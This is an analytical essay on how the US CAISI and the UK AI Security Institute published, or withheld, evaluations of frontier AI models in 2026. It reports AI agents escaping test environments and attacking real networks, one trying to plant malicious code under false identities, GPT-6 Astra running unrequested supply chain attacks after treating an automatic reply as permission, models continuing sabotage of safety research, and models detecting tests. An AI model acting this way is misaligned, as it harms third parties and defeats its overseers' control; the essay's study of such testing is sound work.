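Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer systems. Section 3, on AI models, gave 60 days to act to the Treasury, the Defense Department through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through the head of CISA. The Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, was only among the officials they had to consult. The 2024 memorandum had made CAISI the lead for unclassified testing, so the order reduced the civilian side's role, at least for cyber tests.

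Clause (a) requires the departments to develop "a classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. This makes the government's own benchmark secret, but a university with no government tie can still run public hacking challenges on a released model and publish the scores.

The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others. Read strictly, the phrase refers only to the threshold. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Tech Policy Press), Hickok (2026) takes it to mean that the director also decides whether each model crosses that threshold. Another clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies but doesn't name the official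 who answers. On either reading, an intelligence agency decides what counts as dangerous, and section 3 provides no appeal.

Clause (a) also provides for "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", the only mention of researchers in section 3. The clause does not define what is appropriate, set a deadline or require an explanation for a refusal, and the order's closing section rules out any right enforceable in court. Sharing also differs from publication, because a researcher who receives a classified assessment may have to submit her later papers for review.

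Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early. The access period ends at the planned release to those partners, which may come well before the public release. The clause does not require a report when the access ends.

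Under the same clause, developers would give the government access "subject to appropriate confidentiality" and to requirements on cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Since these are conditions on the government's access, they probably bind the officials who test the model and protect the developer. A government tester might then be unable to publish even an unclassified finding. The clause does not stop developers from describing their own models or bind outside researchers who test a model after release. However, it leaves the details of the terms to the framework, which could impose further duties on developers or their partners.

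Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or advance approval for developing or releasing AI models. The clause limits only this section, and the government soon used another power. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to a letter from five Democratic senators that Senator Schiff's office (2026) released. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. The finding was unpublished, so outside researchers had no chance to check it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The department fully lifted the controls after 18 days.

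The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies gaps that the order leaves for its implementers. The order defines a covered frontier model only by a threshold to be set later, and developers can decline to take part. The report also notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing, so the order did not withdraw any promise to publish.

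### An instruction known through unnamed sources

The public learned of the halt from a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, which the Hindustan Times carried. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had instructed CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the order. CAISI could continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. According to the report, the halt was temporary, and the officials gave no reason for it other than implementing the order.

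The other reasons are inferences. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model testing. Some were upset with him because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. These are rivals' anonymous interpretations of a colleague's motives, so they deserve less weight than the report of the instruction itself. The White House did not deny the instruction, but a spokeswoman said the entire administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross.

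CAISI's announcement of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had disappeared in May. According to the same report, White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they completed the order. Three days after signing the order, the President issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to work with industry on the security of AI, possibly through joint testing. The Hindustan Times noted that a national security memo from that week, apparently this one, names security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI.

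There is little sign that the largest developers wanted the reports stopped. OpenAI talked with officials about the importance of preserving CAISI's power, and publicly called for giving it more resources and responsibilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, worried that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment, whoever ran it.

### Reasons for a pause, and objections to it

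A government has good reasons to keep a cyber benchmark secret. Hickok, who opposes much of the order, accepts that classification prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Also, if the threshold were published, a developer that wanted to avoid review could train or present a model so that it scored just under the threshold.

Even scores from public tests could reveal the threshold if people knew which models were covered. In early June the departments had not yet decided what they needed to protect. A pause, which they could lift at any time, would keep them from publishing a report they could not recall.

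Another risk of reports on freely downloadable models is that criminals can learn which model is best at hacking and whether it refuses to help. The developer cannot fix or withdraw copies that people already have. The danger became concrete in July when, according to the five senators, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network without being told to.

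These arguments strongly support keeping the tasks and the threshold secret, and reasonably support a two-month pause. They are less persuasive for a longer halt or for subjects other than hacking. Defenders also need to know which downloadable models are dangerous or easy to hijack. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made this point in a letter to Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that CAISI's published findings on DeepSeek let researchers, developers and businesses avoid unsafe products.

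Hickok objects that the order lacks the usual checks on government product testing. Agencies that judge medicines, cars or environmental permits use some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or independent experts can later examine. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO. Academics and smaller companies cannot know the threshold, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently.

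Consistency is the most important of these for research and for fair competition. If two developers submit similar models and only one has to delay its release, nobody without access to the secret benchmark can tell whether the models really differed. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* adds that no outside party with the technical expertise is in place to catch errors, and that no criteria for trusted partners have been established. Secrecy could therefore keep a badly designed benchmark in use longer.

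Hickok goes too far in claiming that nobody can seek information through freedom-of-information requests. The order does not suspend freedom-of-information law, and a nonprofit sued under that law within three months. She also predicted more broadly that secrecy would spread from the order to other work. She cited the halt at CAISI as evidence, but CAISI's later reports complicate that claim.

### Two Chinese models in July

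The halt ended for at least one kind of report during the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a 21-page study of a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its cover is dated 8 July, but it includes the developer's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI cannot have completed the public version before then. Z.ai had released the model on 16 June, so the delay was at least 31 days, similar to the 28 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

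CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but that it trailed the leading American models. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private.

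For comparison, CAISI published detailed scores for American models, including these percentages:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive: difficult hacking challenges | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench: rewriting software in another programming language (private) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
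| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

ExploitBench gives a model a flawed version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, together with the patch that fixes the flaw. The model must build the most powerful attack it can. Testers record 16 kinds of success, ranging from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. The score is the share of these that the model achieves across 41 flaws. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models is far larger than the margin of error of about one point.

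CAISI had run the American models in these tests with their system-level safeguards disabled, which reduces refusals. It published cyber scores for these models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about six weeks after the President ordered a classified cyber benchmark. Such scores could still be published despite classification and the halt. Officials seem to have accepted them as a measure of how far a Chinese model lagged, though CAISI published no report on any of the American models themselves.

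The report also found that none of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit without such framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Judged on completeness, the public report was good. CAISI kept its biology questions and some other test sets private, but it described them and explained how it had scored the answers.

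CAISI's second report in July was a preliminary assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI and UK AISI tested the model together and published the assessment on 23 July (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'*). NIST reported that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.2. Neither Chinese model ran its own code on the target, whereas the leading American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Withholding CAISI's results would have protected little, since UK AISI could probably have published its own tests anyway.

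### The count before and after June

Seven CAISI reports on particular models are known up to the end of November 2026, including those it wrote with UK AISI.

| Period | Reports on US models | Reports on Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0 |
| December 2024 | 1 (o1) | 0 |
| January to August 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| September 2025 | 0 | 1 (several DeepSeek models) |
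| October 2025 to April 2026 | 0 | 1 (Kimi K2 Thinking) |
| May 2026 | 0 | 1 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| June 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| July 2026 | 0 | 2 (GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3) |
| August to November 2026 | 0 | 0 |

CAISI had published nothing on an individual American model for almost 18 months before the halt. Its reports on American models ended with the Biden administration, long before there was a classified benchmark to protect. Cairncross's instruction therefore cannot have caused them to stop, though it may have made them harder to resume. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations it could have drawn on.

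The overall rate did not fall either. CAISI published five reports in the 18 months or so before June 2026, about one every four months, and two in the following six months, though these numbers are too small to prove much. Both later reports came out in the same month, and none has appeared in the four months since, but CAISI had earlier gone nine months without publishing, with no known instruction to stop. NIST's list of AI news shows no further model assessment up to mid-November, but it omits the GLM-5.2 report, so it could have omitted others.

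The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. CAISI had paused its model reports in June, but it published two on Chinese models in July before apparently stopping again. Nobody has said publicly whether Cairncross lifted his instruction in July, made exceptions for foreign models or never meant it to cover them.

### Missing findings on propaganda

CAISI's reports on Chinese models did drop one subject, propaganda and censorship. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan told CAISI to study whether such models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points or censor answers, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". NIST's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking used a "CCP alignment score" to compare the model with others, including OpenAI's GPT-5. The GLM-5.2 report has no such score and no section on propaganda or censorship.

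Representative Ro Khanna complained about this in a 13 August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing information on content manipulation and that this left a critical gap in the government's understanding of Chinese AI. He asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda at all.

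Khanna's evidence is weaker than his letter suggests. The Kimi K3 assessment was preliminary and dealt with cyber abilities, so nobody would expect it to include a propaganda score. That leaves one full report without a propaganda section. CAISI may have run the tests and withheld the results, or skipped the tests to finish sooner. Classification is an unlikely explanation because anyone can download the model, ask it about Chinese politics and publish the answers. An academic group could replace these missing findings much more easily than it could replace missing results for an unreleased American model.

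### Guidance continued

CAISI also kept publishing advice. On 16 October, it joined two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, as described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The document covers cases where an agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaks through its operator's controls. Its recommendations include giving agents as little access as possible and planning for them to find security flaws often.

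The guidance drew partly on CAISI's experience running secure tests on advanced models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Some lessons from unpublished evaluations therefore reached the public, without the models' names or scores. The guidance can help developers make their own tests safer, but researchers cannot learn from it how often any particular model escaped control.

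The agencies asked companies to be more open than CAISI was about its own tests. They encouraged developers to report incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA, and to share details with the public as early as feasible where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that NIST also published the findings of an AI incident workshop with more than 400 participants. Together with the DualChem benchmark, which Scale AI released that October, these publications show that the restriction covered results about named models, not everything CAISI worked on.

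### The framework that stayed secret

The deadline for the voluntary framework was 1 August. The White House completed it that month but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported. The framework should contain the nondisclosure terms. Until it is released, outsiders cannot know whether a participating developer may publish its own account of a government test, or whether a trusted partner may report what it finds.

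Members of Congress had already asked for more openness. In a letter of 26 June, Budd supported a role for the NSA but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help future researchers and the companies that build benchmarks. He also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments, although it gives that decision to the departments jointly.

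On 3 August, the five Democratic senators wrote to ask what standards officials use to judge a model dangerous and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They also asked how a company could rebut a finding and how officials keep records when they informally ask a developer to change a model. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The administration could have published the framework in the same form, with its terms and procedures in the open part and the benchmark and threshold in the annex.

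In his letter, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the blocked reports and the deleted announcement by 1 September. Despite pressure from both parties, the framework was still unreleased when CBS News reported nine days later. Letters from individual members of Congress do not oblige an agency to release anything, but a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act can if a court finds that no exemption applies.

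The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed such a suit after requesting the framework. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the government responded with 132 almost entirely redacted pages from the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, found little in them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US Chief Technology Officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told him that secrecy invites corruption, as well as mistakes that more transparency could prevent.

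In September the administration and Protect Democracy agreed on producing documents. But The Information reported that another White House office, the Office of the National Cyber Director, declined in late October to produce key documents. Most of the 30 withheld records were messages to developers about trusted partners, so releasing them might have shown how the framework worked in practice without revealing its full text. Classification was only one of the grounds for withholding these messages, so declassifying them would not have been enough to make them public.

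### A vacant post, a new name and a line to the White House

In the middle of these disputes, Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months as CAISI's director. He had taken over after Collin Burns, who held the job for four days. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI. Khanna's letter calls Fall's departure a resignation in one place and an ouster in another, and cites no evidence that it was connected to the reports.

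The order of events helps separate the effect of the vacancy from that of political control. Fall was still in charge in June, so the vacancy cannot explain the halt. News of his resignation broke on 20 July, and the Kimi K3 assessment appeared three days later, so his departure did not immediately stop publication either. The vacancy better explains some of the silence since August. An acting director who also runs NIST has less time to prepare a contentious report, and perhaps less standing to defend it. The centre was also losing staff and had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press.

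Classification explains why the government's benchmark and threshold, and perhaps part of the framework, are secret. It does not explain why a web page that contained no test results was deleted, or why CAISI published American models' cyber scores in July but no report on an American model. The best-supported explanation for the June halt is that the White House wanted to control the process, since its officials reportedly gave the instruction. Developers' confidentiality may be enough to explain the lack of reports on American models, because that gap began in 2025, before the halt.

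In the autumn CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and directed agencies by executive order to use it in official communications. By 30 September NIST had applied it to its main AI page, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017).

The new name brought little visible change to the centre's duties. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists it as the lead for "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that could threaten national security. It also still assesses "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' systems, a duty included in the US Department of Commerce's 2025 description of its mandate. The subject that Khanna found missing therefore remained part of its job. Neither duty requires the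 centre to publish its results.

A larger change may have come without any formal decision. Two former officials told the Associated Press that centre staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office that the article does not name. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some people saw an advantage in the arrangement, because closeness to the President could bring the centre more attention and money. The arrangement could also make interference harder to trace, because a White House official who asks by telephone for a softer conclusion may leave no document for a court or a journalist to request.

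The White House was also building its own structure for AI policy. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports directly to the President and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. No public evidence shows that this is the office that CAISI's staff report to. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that on 12 November the administration's AI task force discussed national standards under which developers would report safety incidents.

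On 3 December the task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to announce by then how they would introduce internal controls, and aimed to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the reported milestones requires anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

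## The United Kingdom from 2023 to 2026: a security institute that publishes

The British government also put its AI testers in a civilian department, but they still publish reports on named American models, which CAISI stopped doing after 2024. The government launched UK AISI, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three functions: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and exchanging information with companies, other governments, academics and the public. The institute is not a regulator, and developers remain responsible for deciding whether to release a model.

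One body therefore both tests AI for the government and does publishable research. DSIT argued that only governments can test for national security risks, because the testing requires "access to very sensitive knowledge". It also promised that the institute would "make its work available to the world", but later in the paper softened this to sharing findings "appropriately".

### Ties to GCHQ, and a new name

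The institute's most visible link to the intelligence services is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises the public on computer security. According to UK AISI's list of its posts, it worked with the NCSC in September 2025 on a study of how to report flaws in AI safeguards, and in spring 2026 on advice about cyber defence. The NCSC also advises on the simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, that the institute uses to test how well models can hack.

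NSA specialists gave CAISI similar help with its test of OpenAI's o1 in 2024. But the NCSC has more reason than a purely secret agency to want results released, because it regularly publishes warnings and needs evidence to support them. It presumably also knows things about attackers that it cannot share. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, notes that a detailed account of how someone might cause harm often requires "highly sensitive information" about the people who might do it.

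The institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name on 14 February 2025. The change was smaller than it sounds, because DSIT had put both safety and security within its scope from the start, and the institute had begun work on criminal misuse by October 2024. It seems to have moved away from one early subject, social bias in chatbots. In 2024 it had described a test in which a chatbot recommended a diplomatic career to a teenager with affluent parents 93 per cent of the time, but to a less affluent one 13 per cent of the time. No later title in its list of posts mentions this kind of bias. The institute continued its research on persuasion, voters and flattery by chatbots, and on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

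The institute did not publish less after its name changed. Its list has 25 posts from the year or so before the change and 41 from the first ten months of 2026.

### What the institute publishes, and who sees it first

UK AISI set out its publication rule in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the tests. It aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. The rule does not define "sensitive", set a deadline for publication, or name an official who decides what to publish, so outsiders have no published standard to hold the institute to when a result is missing.

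The institute has been more open about its methods than this rule requires. In April 2024 it released Inspect, the software that runs its tests, for anyone to use. It later released dozens of tests, and in June 2026 it added parts of the computer systems behind its research. It now seems to keep confidential mainly particular tasks, accounts of possible attackers, and whatever developers reveal about their models.

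According to *Early lessons*, the institute protects this material by dividing staff into groups with different access, keeping a named list for each group, and giving people only the information they need. It uses code names for each main AI company and each test of an unreleased model. These measures separate data and, to some extent, people within a single institution.

The institute also writes and approves its methods and a draft report before it receives a model. The draft covers the background, the scoring rules and the kinds of headline finding to expect. Preparing these early saves time when a release is close. It may also make interference harder, because an official who wanted a softer conclusion would have to depart from a format the institute had already approved.

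Developers receive findings before releasing a model, so they can still improve its safeguards, but they don't automatically learn everything. The institute wants to tell them enough to trust the results without revealing its full method, and it wants guarantees that they will not record its questions. In October 2024 it was still deciding how to tell a developer about findings that might affect national security.

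Neither document grants or rules out a developer's right to contest a public report or demand cuts. Any such terms may be in the institute's agreements with the companies, which OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes as voluntary. A developer can also respond publicly, as OpenAI did in December 2026 after the institute reported on the company's newest models. OpenAI pointed out that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

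### Alignment research uses the same unreleased models

The institute separates the outside research it funds from its testing more clearly than it separates its own research. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 projects through the Alignment Project, and total funding from the institute and its partners reached £27 million. Researchers on these projects can work without seeing a secret test or an unreleased model. Their freedom to publish depends on their grant terms, such as whether a funder may review a draft.

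Inside the institute, alignment research and pre-release testing overlap. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. The four models included an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. The researchers could read the full private reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Access to an unreleased model thus improved the research without preventing its publication.

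The institute published another round of these tests in April 2026, again naming the models. When testers gave the models a sabotage attempt already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. The institute urged caution because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

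These studies do not need weapons knowledge, so they are easier to publish than most government testing. Full separation, with researchers who publish openly kept away from unreleased models, would have prevented them from studying Opus 4.5 before its release.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

The American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The public could not use the model, but the institute published results on its hacking ability within two weeks of the announcement.

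UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In one, capture-the-flag challenges, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. The institute divided these challenges into four difficulty levels and generally ran each model five times. At the two harder levels, it allowed up to 50 million tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes) per run. No model could complete any expert task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of them.

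The other test used two cyber ranges, where a model must combine many steps into a single attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours.

| Result on "The Last Ones" | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 22 | 16 |

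Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, so the result shows that the model can complete the attack but not how reliably. Mythos Preview did not complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching those systems, so the institute did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

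The institute's ranges had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

The report leaves out the private tasks, the score on each task and the logs of what the model did. Outsiders can still learn a good deal about the range, because the institute had described it in a separate paper. The report also does not mention whether the institute had switched off the model's safeguards. The institute probably had, since it later described disabling developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking, as standard in its cyber tests. A reader in April could not have known this, though it affects how the results compare with those of a model in ordinary use.

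Two follow-up reports made the results more useful by showing how they changed. Digital Today reported that on 30 April the institute gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an average score of 71.4 per cent on its hardest tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. The lower figure for Mythos may come from a different set of tasks or a different version. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten.

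### The test that reached real people

The institute tested GPT-6 Astra after a failure in one of its own earlier tests. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a testing system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a cyber test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to seek approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

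The test compared two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. The institute found 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, which it could do as a "trusted testing partner". It admitted that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved, that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and that errors in some instructions had made the task look impossible by the intended route.

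The institute published this account on 4 August (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026), a week after it discovered the problem. It had first warned GitHub, which hosted the software project, and it planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. This is better evidence of openness than a report on a company's model, because the institute was exposing its own mistakes. However, it left the seven models' scores on the two ranges out of its public post.

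### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September the institute reported how often GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks nobody had asked for. It had tested the model before release in an isolated simulation without internet access, and had switched off the cyber classifiers. Testers gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at a task, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. They then watched for supply chain attacks on targets outside the permitted area. Such attacks reach their victims through software the victims already trust.

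| Model | Runs with a completed supply chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

These figures appear in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which doesn't give the number of runs. The percentages would fit 14 attacks in 48 runs and 3 attacks in 48 runs, but they would also fit other totals.

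The institute also checked whether unclear instructions had caused the attacks. It rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Astra often sent a request for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its private reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The older models never requested permission, a difference that a count of attacks alone would have missed. Developers can use this difference to decide how an agent should treat an unclear reply.

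The main weakness is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it. The institute thought the model might attempt such attacks elsewhere, partly because of what had happened in July. The published comparison covers only OpenAI's models, so it does not show whether Astra was worse than its competitors. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, but Help Net Security's account gives no result with the classifiers switched on, so readers cannot tell from it how well the safeguards work.

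OpenAI reportedly published some of these findings before the institute did. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an account of its testing, came out on 3 September, 25 days before the institute's post. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the LessWrong forum, includes the institute's finding that Astra attacked open-source providers in simulations. A short early notice from the developer and a fuller report from the tester work well together, as long as the tester can still publish if the developer leaves something out.

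OpenAI continued to give the institute unreleased models. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had completed "Zero Energy", its hardest range, in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had completed it in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had spent five months building the range and had expected no model released in 2026 to complete it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The NCSC had helped review the range's security design.

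UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, a point the April report on Mythos Preview had left unclear. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the institute also disclosed a fault in its network that gave the models a better starting position than intended. The range had automatic protection but no human defenders. In advice published alongside the results, the NCSC warned against treating them as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

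### How much it published in 2026

The institute's list of posts runs to late October, but it published at least two more, on 23 November and 1 December. Some posts have no date and can only be placed between dated ones, so some monthly totals are ranges. The right-hand column counts only posts about particular models, not general studies that compare several models to explain a method.

| Month of 2026 | All posts | Posts about particular models |
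|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | 0 |
| February | 5 to 9 | 0 |
| March | 1 to 7 | 0 |
| April | 6 to 8 | 3 (Mythos Preview; GPT-5.5; sabotage tests of Claude models) |
| May | 4 | 1 (newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5) |
| June | 3 to 4 | 0 |
| July | 6 to 7 | 2 (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro; Kimi K3, with CAISI) |
| August | 1 to 2 | 1 (the July incident) |
| September | 1 to 2 | 1 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| October | 6 | 1 (why Mythos 5 misbehaved in July) |
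| November | At least 1 | 0 |
| December | At least 1 | 1 (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The year's total is at least 43 posts, and ten of them are about particular models. Eight of those ten are about American models, including two about the July incident.

There is also good evidence that the institute keeps many results private. It had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024 and had carried out "several" such tests by October, but it did not publish its first report on one until November. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* contrasts two detailed public evaluations with 22 models that the institute had tested but not named. A single study can cover many models, so the difference does not necessarily mean that 20 reports were withheld.

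The institute publishes some of its private test results in combined form. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AI models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 10 per cent two years earlier. The time its testers needed to find a jailbreak that worked on almost any dangerous request had risen from minutes to several hours. Combined results show trends while protecting individual developers, but customers cannot use them to choose between two products.

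In its December 2026 post, the institute wrote that the models' abilities "likely exceed what we have shared in this blog". Engadget took this to mean that the tests had measured a minimum. Better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could all have produced higher scores. The sentence is easy to misread as an admission that the institute was hiding results.

### Other explanations for the British record

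The institute has not separated secret and open work very strictly. It does both in one organisation, limits access internally, and takes advice from a part of GCHQ. Its record is therefore better evidence that a tester with close ties to an intelligence agency can still publish than that separation works. Several other things may also explain why the institute publishes.

Money is one of them. CAISI's budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. According to UK AISI, DSIT employed one AI researcher when the institute's first chair arrived in June 2023, and within a year the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. A larger staff can test more models and write more reports. Yet CAISI could afford a detailed July study of GLM-5.2 that included American models' scores. Its smaller budget probably explains part of why it published less,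 but not why it published nothing on individual American models.

Britain also has few leading AI developers of its own to protect. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and expanded its research agreement with the institute in December 2025. No post in the institute's 2026 list names one of Google's Gemini models in its title or summary, while several name models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is weak evidence that a government publishes more freely about foreign companies, because Gemini may appear in the detailed results, and the institute may have had less access to it or found less to report. Whether the institute publishes a detailed, critical report on an unreleased Gemini model would be a much better test.

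Developers can withdraw from voluntary testing in both countries, so the risk of withdrawal cannot explain the difference between the two. OpenAI continued to cooperate after the unflattering September report, perhaps because the institute chose its words carefully or because outside testing gives a company credibility. The institute's dependence on developers still affects what it can study. Souly and colleagues, for example, could read the private reasoning of Anthropic's models but not OpenAI's.

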